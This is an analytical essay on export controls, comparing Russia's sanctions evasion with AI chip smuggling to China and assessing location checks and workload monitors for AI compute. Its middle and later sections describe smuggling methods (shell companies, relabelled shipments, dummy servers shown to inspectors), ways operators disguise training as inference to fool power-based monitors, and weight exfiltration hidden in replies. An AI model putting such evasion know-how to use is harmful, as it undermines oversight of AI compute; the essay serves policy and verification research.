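Measuring imports in dollars can make a control look weaker than it is. Bank of Finland research reported by Fortune (2025) found that the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76 percent between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13 percent, which means Russia was paying about twice as much for each one.

*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that even exporters in countries that had not joined the sanctions charged Russia much higher prices. According to UNITED24 Media, the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87 percent on average over those three years, compared with 9 percent for other customers. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimated that prices of high-priority goods rose by 122 percent after the invasion. They attribute price rises across Russia's imports mainly to exporters taking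 larger profits once Western competitors had left.

Risinger and Hilgenstock's evidence is more mixed. In 2025 Russia paid China roughly four times what China's other customers paid for high-priority goods. But for most of the war, it paid less than 50 percent above the world price for its imports from all sources. Both can be true, because goods that China sells cheaply elsewhere may still cost about the world average after a large mark-up. Even before the war, Russia paid China more than other customers did, perhaps because it bought better versions or smaller quantities. All these studies calculate prices by dividing a shipment's value by the number or weight of the items in it, so a change in quality can look like a change in price.

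A Western official told reporters that an 80 percent price rise almost halves what Russia can buy. This is correct if Russia's budget is fixed, since the same money buys 56 percent as much. But Russia's military spending rose from 3.6 percent of its economy in 2021 to an estimated 7.1 percent in 2024, so it could pay more for parts by spending less on other things.

There is less evidence about delay. The clearest sign is the five months of low imports in 2022, though Russia's stockpile could have softened their effect. Even a short delay can matter in a war, because a missile delayed from January to March can't be fired in the months between. But once a factory has adjusted to longer delivery times and keeps more parts in stock, it can return to its earlier rate of production.

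### Failure or costly brake?

The main evidence that the rules have failed is the foreign parts Ukrainians find in the wreckage of Russian weapons. By 30 September 2026, the Ukrainian government's database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, listed 6,107 foreign parts from 208 weapons. In January 2024 Ukraine had listed about 2,800, of which 95 percent came from companies in coalition countries and 72 percent from American companies. YAC News reports that a drone shot down near Kyiv contained American chips dated March 2026. The chips reached the battlefield at most about eight months after they were made, so Russia can't have been relying only on old stock.

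Russia was also building more weapons. Ukraine estimated that Russian missile production rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 a month at the end of 2023.

Those who think the controls have slowed Russia cite lost revenue at Russian companies. Egorov and colleagues found that companies that had imported goods before they were restricted lost 14 percent of their revenue compared with similar companies that had not. The loss was about 20 percent in science and technology, and it also appeared among companies that had held military contracts. GAO reported in September 2025 that the controls had hindered Russia's access to military technology without preventing it. The Commerce Department estimated that in 2023 Russia could not import about $5 billion of the critical goods it probably wanted.

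Much of this evidence is compatible. The number of parts in the Ukrainian database grows as investigators open more weapons, and it doesn't show how many weapons Russia failed to build. Missile production has risen, but it might have risen faster without the controls. A fall in companies' revenue doesn't prove that Russia made fewer missiles, because the government could give missile factories first claim on scarce chips and leave civilian companies short.

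Deciding between the two views requires an estimate of how many weapons Russia could have made with unrestricted access to parts, and nobody has published a convincing one. GAO also criticised the US government for not setting measurable targets, such as a percentage fall in imports of high-priority goods. The evidence does show that the controls failed to keep the parts from Russia but made many of them more expensive and reduced total imports of restricted goods. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner similarly says in BlackSeaNews' *«Вони щось не те роблять»* that the restrictions get results, but not enough of them.

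### How AI chips differ from missile parts

Accelerators should be easier to track than the parts in a missile. The H20s that Chinese companies ordered in 2025 cost about $12,000 each, so a maker can afford to record where each one goes. Few companies make accelerators, whereas Russia's imports included chips from Intel, Analog Devices, AMD, Texas Instruments and many others. Distributors resell those chips in large numbers. But the high price of accelerators also gives smugglers more profit per chip and makes even a small shipment worth smuggling.

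Raising the price of electronics would probably do more to limit AI than to limit missiles. If electronics make up 5 percent of a missile's cost, doubling their price raises the missile's cost by only 5 percent. If accelerators make up two thirds of a data centre's cost, doubling their price cuts the computing that the same budget buys to 60 percent. That would matter to a state that wants to use AI to reason about every message its people send. It might not matter to the hacking group with 78 accelerators, because its chips would cost $2.3 million at an assumed $30,000 each, and it could rent them for far less.

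Risinger and colleagues argue that Russia needs so many parts that it depends on whole countries that don't enforce the controls, as well as on ingenious smuggling. By comparison, the surveillance programme in the earlier example needs 23,000 accelerators, which would cost about $700 million at the same assumed price, less than Russia spent on high-priority goods in an average month of 2023.

Russia also has to keep buying electronics, because every missile it fires destroys the ones inside, so the allies get repeated chances to find a supplier, deter a bank or close a route. Someone who buys accelerators may need to succeed only once, so a control that catches most shipments but misses one large order may fail. Renting accelerators is closer to the Russian case, because the provider can end the rental at any time.

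A chip inside a missile needs no repairs or updates after it leaves the factory, whereas a large AI cluster needs spare parts and software that works with its particular chips. Losing the maker's support would therefore weaken a cluster, but only gradually.

Investigators would also have less evidence for tracing AI chips than they have for tracing weapons parts. Ukraine can open a fallen drone, read the markings on its chips and ask the maker who bought them. A fraudulent email or a piece of malicious software does not contain the serial number of the accelerator that produced it. Unless a cloud provider's records connect the attack to a customer, officials may never learn which chips the attacker used or which seller to investigate.

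## How are controlled AI chips diverted, and would location checks stop it?

Investigators can trace a server by its serial number. In November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips, matched the serial numbers of machines reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte said it had shipped them under an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). If the machines did reach Shanghai, somebody moved them there after a sale that had looked lawful.

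### From a shell company to a Chinese buyer

A smuggler first needs a company that sellers will accept as a customer. Prosecutors allege that four men used a fake property business in Tampa, Florida, to send hundreds of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia without a licence, according to Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025). For larger orders, a smuggler can set up a real cloud company abroad, use some of the chips there and send the rest on.

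The company then gives the seller a false end user or destination, and the goods travel to a third country. The manufacturer may inspect the site if the order is large. One broker arranged the sale of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million to a Chinese appliance company. According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Nvidia required an inspection because of the order's size, to check that the equipment was properly installed. But an inspection only shows where servers are on that day, and the owner can dismantle them afterwards. The owner can also show the inspectors imitations while the real servers are already on their way to China.

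For the last stage, smugglers have used tricks as simple as relabelling shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Once the chips are in China, distributors can sell them openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

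Many shipments are small. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of an eight-chip server. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts.

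### Guilty pleas and open cases

The clearest proved case is part of Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation into chip smuggling. The Justice Department announced that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling, and that the government had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Epoch AI attributes 1,776 H100s to the company in its list of cases and, citing the plea deal, believes they reached China. The announcement also covered two other businessmen in custody, but the accusations against them were still unproven.

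In a much larger case, prosecutors announced in March 2026 that Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, had been arrested. They accuse him of organising a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department alleges that the defendants used false documents, a complicated shipping route and dummy servers to mislead inspectors. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not name Supermicro in the case, according to Fortune (2026).

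The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the sham company bought. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. They also allege that most of the other servers went there, arguing that the company had no capacity to store or use so many. Epoch AI estimates that the purchases contained about 80,000 chips. If the allegations are true, this scheme moved more than 40 times as many chips as the Hao Global case.

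Sellers turn some smugglers away. Prosecutors charged three people in a second case involving Supermicro servers, but the accused never received any chips from Nvidia. An Nvidia spokesperson told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that this showed the company's checks worked well. The checks stopped those buyers, but a failed attempt is poor evidence about buyers who passed the same checks.

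### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia counted the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. The gap of about 50,000 is grounds for suspecting that chips went to China, but it does not prove it, because some might have been in storage, in transit or with another lawful owner.

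According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

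Unnamed officials told The New York Times that the Commerce Department halted its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from a senior Commerce official. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

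On 23 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, so American suppliers now need a licence to deal with them and will probably not get one. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had happened. Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). By 1 December nobody had published any charges against the company.

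The rack in Shanghai strengthens the suspicion but does not confirm it. The data centre where it reportedly stood has links to Alice Huang, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026). But Gigabyte shipped the equipment months after Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed, and a few racks would not account for 50,000 chips.

Nvidia's defence depends on the knowledge test in export law. Its co-founder Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, told two congressional committees on 1 December that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. According to the senior Democrat on one committee, Jensen Huang acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. That does not amount to an admission about Megaspeed.

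BIS could have removed any doubt about Nvidia's knowledge by sending it a formal letter requiring a licence for sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia says no such letter covered Megaspeed. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Senate committee chairman has demanded a list of all the letters BIS has sent since January 2025.

### How many chips have reached China?

CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It used known cases to estimate how many smugglers were active and how many chips each one moved, and ran the calculation many times with different assumptions. This method allows for undiscovered smuggling, but the estimate would be wrong if the known cases were unusually large or if sellers had exaggerated their stock to journalists.

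Epoch AI combined two estimates of the total number of chips diverted through the end of 2025. For the first, it counted chips that indictments or news reports described as diverted or missing, discounted doubtful allegations, and assumed that about a quarter of all diversion becomes public. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each handled. The combined estimate had a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

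The first estimate relies heavily on two unproven cases. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of diversions, and Megaspeed accounts for 111,000. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in Malaysia, the total would fall by about 40 percent. Epoch AI allows for this by including the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A ChinaTalk analyst estimates that 452,000 of these were smuggled. The agreement between the ChinaTalk, CNAS and Epoch AI estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk's figure builds on CNAS's number for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method for its estimate of sellers.

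Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling could explain the gap, since the exporter in Malaysia has a legal reason to hide the goods and the Chinese importer does not. Shipments that passed through another port could also explain some of it.

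In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues gave the highest central estimate, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. They point out that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. If a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China records an import from Taiwan.

The 75-fold gap shows that servers take indirect routes, but not that they contain restricted chips, because the customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues use price to tell restricted servers from ordinary ones. The servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than most ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade visible in public statistics was about $11 billion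 or more in 2026.

That $11 billion would not account for 1.5 gigawatts. It would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, or 220,000 chips if every server has eight. A recent Blackwell chip uses about 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so these chips would need about 0.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years or from the firm's private information, including its belief that the largest source is re-export from the United States. The trade figures would miss servers that smugglers declared as toys, and they might include some H200s that the US government had licensed.

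Comparing the 1.5 gigawatts with the other estimates requires guessing which chips are involved. If they were all H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each, there would be about 1.1 million. If they were all B300s, there would be fewer chips, but their combined arithmetic speed would equal that of about 1.5 million H100s.

| Estimate | Period | Amount smuggled | Share of China's AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
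| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 6 percent of inference capacity and 10 percent of training capacity acquired that year |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | About 16 percent, counting rented chips |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | About a third, not counting rented chips |
| Nanos and colleagues | To December 2026 | Roughly 1.1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents | At most 30 to 40 percent, counting rented chips |

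I roughly calculated the last share by substituting the higher figure for smuggled chips into ChinaTalk's total. China's other sources of computing almost certainly grew during 2026, which would make the share lower. CNAS's range for 2024 is 1 to 30 percent for inference and 1 to 40 percent for training, so even the order of magnitude for that year is uncertain. But by any of the later estimates, smugglers have supplied many times the 23,000 chips that the surveillance programme in the earlier example needs.

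### What BIS can inspect

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, and the White House asked Congress to raise it to $313 million for 2026. About $55 million of the 2025 budget paid for export enforcement. By comparison, CNAS calculated that the smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made $140 million in profit. In 2023, BIS completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks worldwide, covering goods of every kind.

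Criminal cases have increased. The Commerce and Justice departments say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. But these cases take a long time. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro shipments to the alleged sham company long before the public heard of the case. Megaspeed had been under investigation for more than two years when the government put it on the Entity List.

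BIS can visit a site in China only if the Chinese government arranges it. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can start putting the company on a list that makes trade with it harder. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the much stricter Entity List. This gives a Chinese company that wants American goods a reason to press for a visit. The policy doesn't help with smuggled chips, because the exporter never declared an address in China for BIS to visit.

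Inspectors are more useful in the countries that the chips pass through. Under the November 2026 rule, advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries need a licence, which should give officials a list of addresses. Officials would still need people to visit the sites more than once and with little warning. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS did not publish its evidence for choosing each country.

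Private companies could do some of the work. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, which would report to BIS and use digital shipping documents. This would make it harder to use false labels when a distributor ships chips to a buyer, but the buyer could still hire a different shipper to send them elsewhere.

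### How a reply time limits distance

CNAS proposes a signed, timed exchange to help verify the location of chips. A reference server at a known place sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key the manufacturer built into it and returns the result. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back:

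maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A signal can't travel faster than light, so each millisecond of reply time allows at most 150 kilometres of distance. Suppose the reference server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. If the reply arrives in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because light would need 25 milliseconds for the round trip.

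A slow reply is much less informative. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 9,000 kilometres, a range that includes both Johor and Shanghai. Congested networks, indirect cables and the time the chip takes to sign all delay the reply, and light travels about a third slower in a fibre-optic cable than in empty space. These delays make a chip seem farther away than it is, so an honest owner might fail the test, but no one can pass it by slowing the signal down.

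The test can rule out China without finding the exact building. The nearest part of mainland China, including the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds must be outside mainland China. This is harder to show near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from it, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in little more than a millisecond to rule out China. Several reference servers in different directions would narrow the area where the chip could be.

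An ordinary computer in Johor could not answer in the chip's place because it would not have the chip's secret key. If a smuggler had it forward the number to the real chip in Shanghai, the reply would come back too late. To pass the check, the smuggler would have to extract the key and copy it to the computer in Johor, so the check depends on the key staying secret. The reference servers need protection too, because anyone who controlled one could falsify its results.

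A smuggler can also disconnect the chip so that it sends no reply. CNAS would therefore require foreign companies to show regularly that their existing chips were not in China before they could import more. This would work best on companies that planned to keep buying. It might not deter a shell company that planned to disappear after one order, but officials would learn which chips had stopped responding and who had sold them. If Megaspeed's chips had been able to respond to such checks, Nvidia might have found out within days whether 50,000 were missing.

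### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has already built some of the technology for location checks. In December 2025 it announced optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor their chips, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The software helps honest owners keep track of their equipment, but a smuggler would not install it.

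The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, described the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. This account comes from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which also reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

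Both statements could be accurate. Engineers can easily measure a reply time, but a compulsory system would have to work for hundreds of thousands of chips behind company firewalls. A field trial would need to establish how often chips that had not been diverted failed to reply in time. If 1 percent of 500,000 such chips missed the deadline each month, officials would have 5,000 false alarms a month to resolve.

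The bill may not require timed signals, because the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections and statements by companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when it should require random ones, because an owner who knows the date can move equipment beforehand. Commerce would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the first requirements, and it could require only what was practicable at the time.

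Some objections concern security, because any function that answers outside messages gives hackers something to attack, and a badly written one might let them disrupt a data centre. Supporters can reply that a location check only has to sign a number and does not need to read the customer's data or be able to switch off the chip. That reduces the risk, but the software would still need careful testing by people outside Nvidia.

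Foreign buyers' trust may be harder to secure. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, and Nvidia said its chips had no back doors or kill switches. Buyers in friendly countries might also worry that a future American government would demand more than a location. A reference server run by the buyer's own government or an independent company could reassure them. Buyers already have to give an address to get a licence, and Huawei can't yet supply enough chips for many of them to switch.

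The bill's future was unsettled in early December 2026. Newsroom America had listed it among three chip-security bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The most prominent would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not yet released the final text.

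### Why small lots matter more for inference

Running a model is easier to split among sites than training one, so someone who only wants to run a model can use whatever chips they can get, perhaps A100s in one city and H100s in another.

The quantities that smugglers sell fit this well. One seller told The New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. An order of 300 is almost four times what the hacking group in the earlier example needs, and could run about 4,000 agents on long tasks by the earlier estimate. The surveillance programme would need 92 orders of 250 to get its 23,000 chips.

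Splitting purchases also changes what a smuggler risks. Suppose officials stop one order in four. A buyer who orders all its chips at once has a 25 percent chance of getting nothing. A buyer who places 92 separate orders will probably lose about a quarter of the chips and can run the model on the rest. But officials will almost certainly discover some of those orders, so the buyer is less likely to keep the programme secret.

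Chips smuggled in small lots can also be used for training once they reach China, because a company can buy many lots and put them together in one building. Scattered purchases therefore don't show that the buyer only wants to run models. CNAS's median estimates suggest that smuggling contributed more to China's training capacity than to its inference capacity in 2024, when Chinese companies could still buy H20s legally.

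Location checks would be better suited to policing this trade than inspections are. An inspector needs about as long to travel to a site with ten servers as to one with a thousand, but software can check each chip's location at almost no cost. The software would have to be on the chips from the start, or be added in an update that their owners couldn't refuse. Smugglers could keep using older chips without it, and those can run most of the dangerous deployments considered earlier.

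Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip, or for what. A chip in Johor that responds within 2 milliseconds could be running a model for a hospital in Kuala Lumpur or an intelligence agency in Beijing. The extra distance to Beijing might delay responses by a tenth of a second, which makes little difference to a task that takes hours. If checks made smuggling harder, more Chinese users would probably try to rent chips abroad, where officials would have to rely on what data centre operators knew about their customers. Chips used by a criminal group in a country with no restrictions, or by a developer running its own agents in Texas, would pass every location check.

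## Can anyone tell a dangerous workload from a harmless one?

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Johor, but enforcing an end-use rule also requires finding out what the chip is doing there. That is hard because a model processes harmful and harmless requests in the same way. Suppose two customers each send a model 2,000 tokens of a company's software and ask it to find the flaws. One works for the company and wants to fix them, while the other wants to break in. In both cases the chip reads the same weights, does the same number of multiplications and returns a reply of about the same length.

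A verifier can start with easier questions. In general, the questions further down this table require more access to the chip or its customers.

| Question | Mechanism | What the verifier observes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip working? | Power meters and heat cameras | Electricity use and heat |
| Is it training a model or running one? | Workload classification | Patterns in power, memory use or network traffic |
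| Which model is it running? | Attestation and recomputation | A signed record of what the chip loaded, or a sample of replies |
| How much is it producing? | Usage meters, network taps and chip licences | Tokens, operations or data sent |
| What is the output for? | Filters and account checks | Requests, replies and the customer's identity |

### Training or inference

A power meter can show that a data centre is busy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this kind of coarse monitoring as ready to use, but notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.

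Workload classification relies on finer patterns. In each step of training, the chip runs text through the model, works backwards to calculate how the weights should change, and then updates them. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw briefly dips. Inference has no backward calculation or update.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They took five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight models and did 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models missing from its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the others. It caught three of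 the disguises at least 99 percent of the time and the hardest one 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule aimed at the hardest disguise raised its detection rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used Nvidia chips' built-in counters, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar figures. Across nine chip models, their classifier recognised training with 98.2 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest disguises. The method suits a cloud company checking on its tenants. It is less suitable for checking on the owner of a data centre, who controls the software that reads the counters and could falsify the results.

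Both classifiers learned from examples of forbidden work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead proposed recording a chip's power draw during permitted work and checking later that its power draw still matched the recording. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this idea on one chip running a small model. The monitor caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 23,000 chips would raise about 2,600 false alarms an hour, though inspectors could respond only when many chips raised an alarm together. A more serious problem is that the monitor can fail without warning if someone has corrupted the original recording.

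A single meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. This worked because large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second. In small-scale tests, hiding that rhythm meant using 93 to 267 percent more computing to train the model equally well. Nobody has yet repeated the work at a real data centre.

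All these experiments treat inference as permitted and training as forbidden. Classification could therefore help a government that sold chips for inference only, as some people wanted to do with the H20. But it wouldn't separate the surveillance programme from a hospital's chatbot, because both would pass as inference. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inference also needs so few chips that checks on chip use would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

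Researchers can classify inference more finely. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that identifies families of inference work with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but its detailed measurements slow the work by a factor of 13 to 54. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite attacks that reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a mixture-of-experts model processed it. An inspector could in principle search for harmful requests this way, but that would invade privacy as much as reading the requests directly and would probably produce more mistakes.

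### Which model is running

A rule might allow a data centre to run only models with approved safeguards. The verifier would then need to know which model the chips were running, and the operator might have reasons to lie. Companies already serve models that differ from what they advertise, perhaps to save money. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, in which 11 gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights.

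One solution is attestation. The model runs inside a protected part of the hardware, which signs a statement of exactly what software and weights it has loaded. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that this is the strongest defence against a provider that secretly swaps models, and that no software test works reliably against a provider determined to cheat. Running a model this way no longer slows it much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after some tuning, protected inference ran almost as fast as ordinary inference.

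A verifier can also recompute a sample of the replies. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, start from the way a model chooses each token. It gives every possible token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce it. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same noise, and calculates for each token:

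divergence = highest noisy score − noisy score of the token the provider sent

If the provider ran the right model, the divergence is nearly always zero. In the researchers' tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and the rest differed because of tiny rounding differences between machines. If the provider compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, the output diverges more often, and 300 tokens were enough to detect this almost perfectly. Checking a reply is also faster than generating it, because the verifier can process the whole reply at once, as in prefill.

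*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of the rounding differences are predictable. They depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, which depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests in the batch. If the operator reports these details, the verifier can usually reproduce the calculation to the last bit, and the check becomes pass or fail. The check could also reveal undeclared requests that the operator had added to a batch.

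*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines the two approaches by letting a customer recompute selected layers of a model inside protected hardware. A zero-knowledge proof would go further by proving a calculation correct without revealing the weights or the request. But proving one 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 41 days, by the figures Karvonen and colleagues quote.

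Recomputation also helps prevent theft. An intruder who controls an inference server could smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary replies. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that their checks would lengthen such a theft from about a day to more than 200 days. This matters for dangerous deployments because a thief can run a stolen model without its owner's controls.

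These methods can show that a chip ran a particular model correctly, which would help if some models were forbidden or only certain versions were allowed. They do not help distinguish between the two customers who want to find flaws in the same software, since both are using the same approved model.

### Measuring and limiting output

Model providers count tokens because they charge for them, but a government that doesn't trust the operator would need its own measurement. A power meter gives a poor one because the energy used per operation varies with the data, the clock speed and the number of bits, all of which the operator can change. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this variation on Nvidia's A100. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity. The figure can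 exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. With the strongest extra checks considered, it fell to 0.059. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, that would still allow hidden work equal to the output of 590 chips, more than seven times what the hacking group in the earlier example needs.

Another option is to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for this, though they have not built it. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the calculation. If a fraction *p* of the records are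 false and the verifier checks *k* of them:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Checking 3,200 records gives a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. This works well against large undeclared workloads, such as a hidden fleet of agents attacking outside computers, but badly against rare misuse. If one request in a million were about making a nerve agent, the verifier would have to check 3.2 million records for the same chance of finding such a request.

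The meter could also go inside the chip. Ansari's hardware paper describes a design in which thousands of small security circuits hold a usage allowance that falls with each calculation. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. The circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Chipmakers and governments would keep control over chips after a sale, much as Cray did over the computer it maintained in New Delhi. A smuggled chip would eventually stop working, and each renewal would be a chance to ask what the owner was using the chip for.

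No working prototype existed when Ansari wrote in April 2026. The paper quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread, so a project started now would take full effect between 2032 and 2034. In Ansari's view, the mechanisms that treaty inspectors would need most, including on-chip metering, are generally the least mature. The licence would also count operations regardless of their purpose.

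Hardware controls could slow a chip down instead of stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and colleagues simulated an A100 with controls on its cache, a small store of fast memory shared by the whole chip. Making the cache slower to respond cut decode speed by 80 percent and hardly affected prefill, while shrinking the cache cut prefill speed by 80 percent and hardly affected decode. The controls need very little extra circuitry, and software can't override them.

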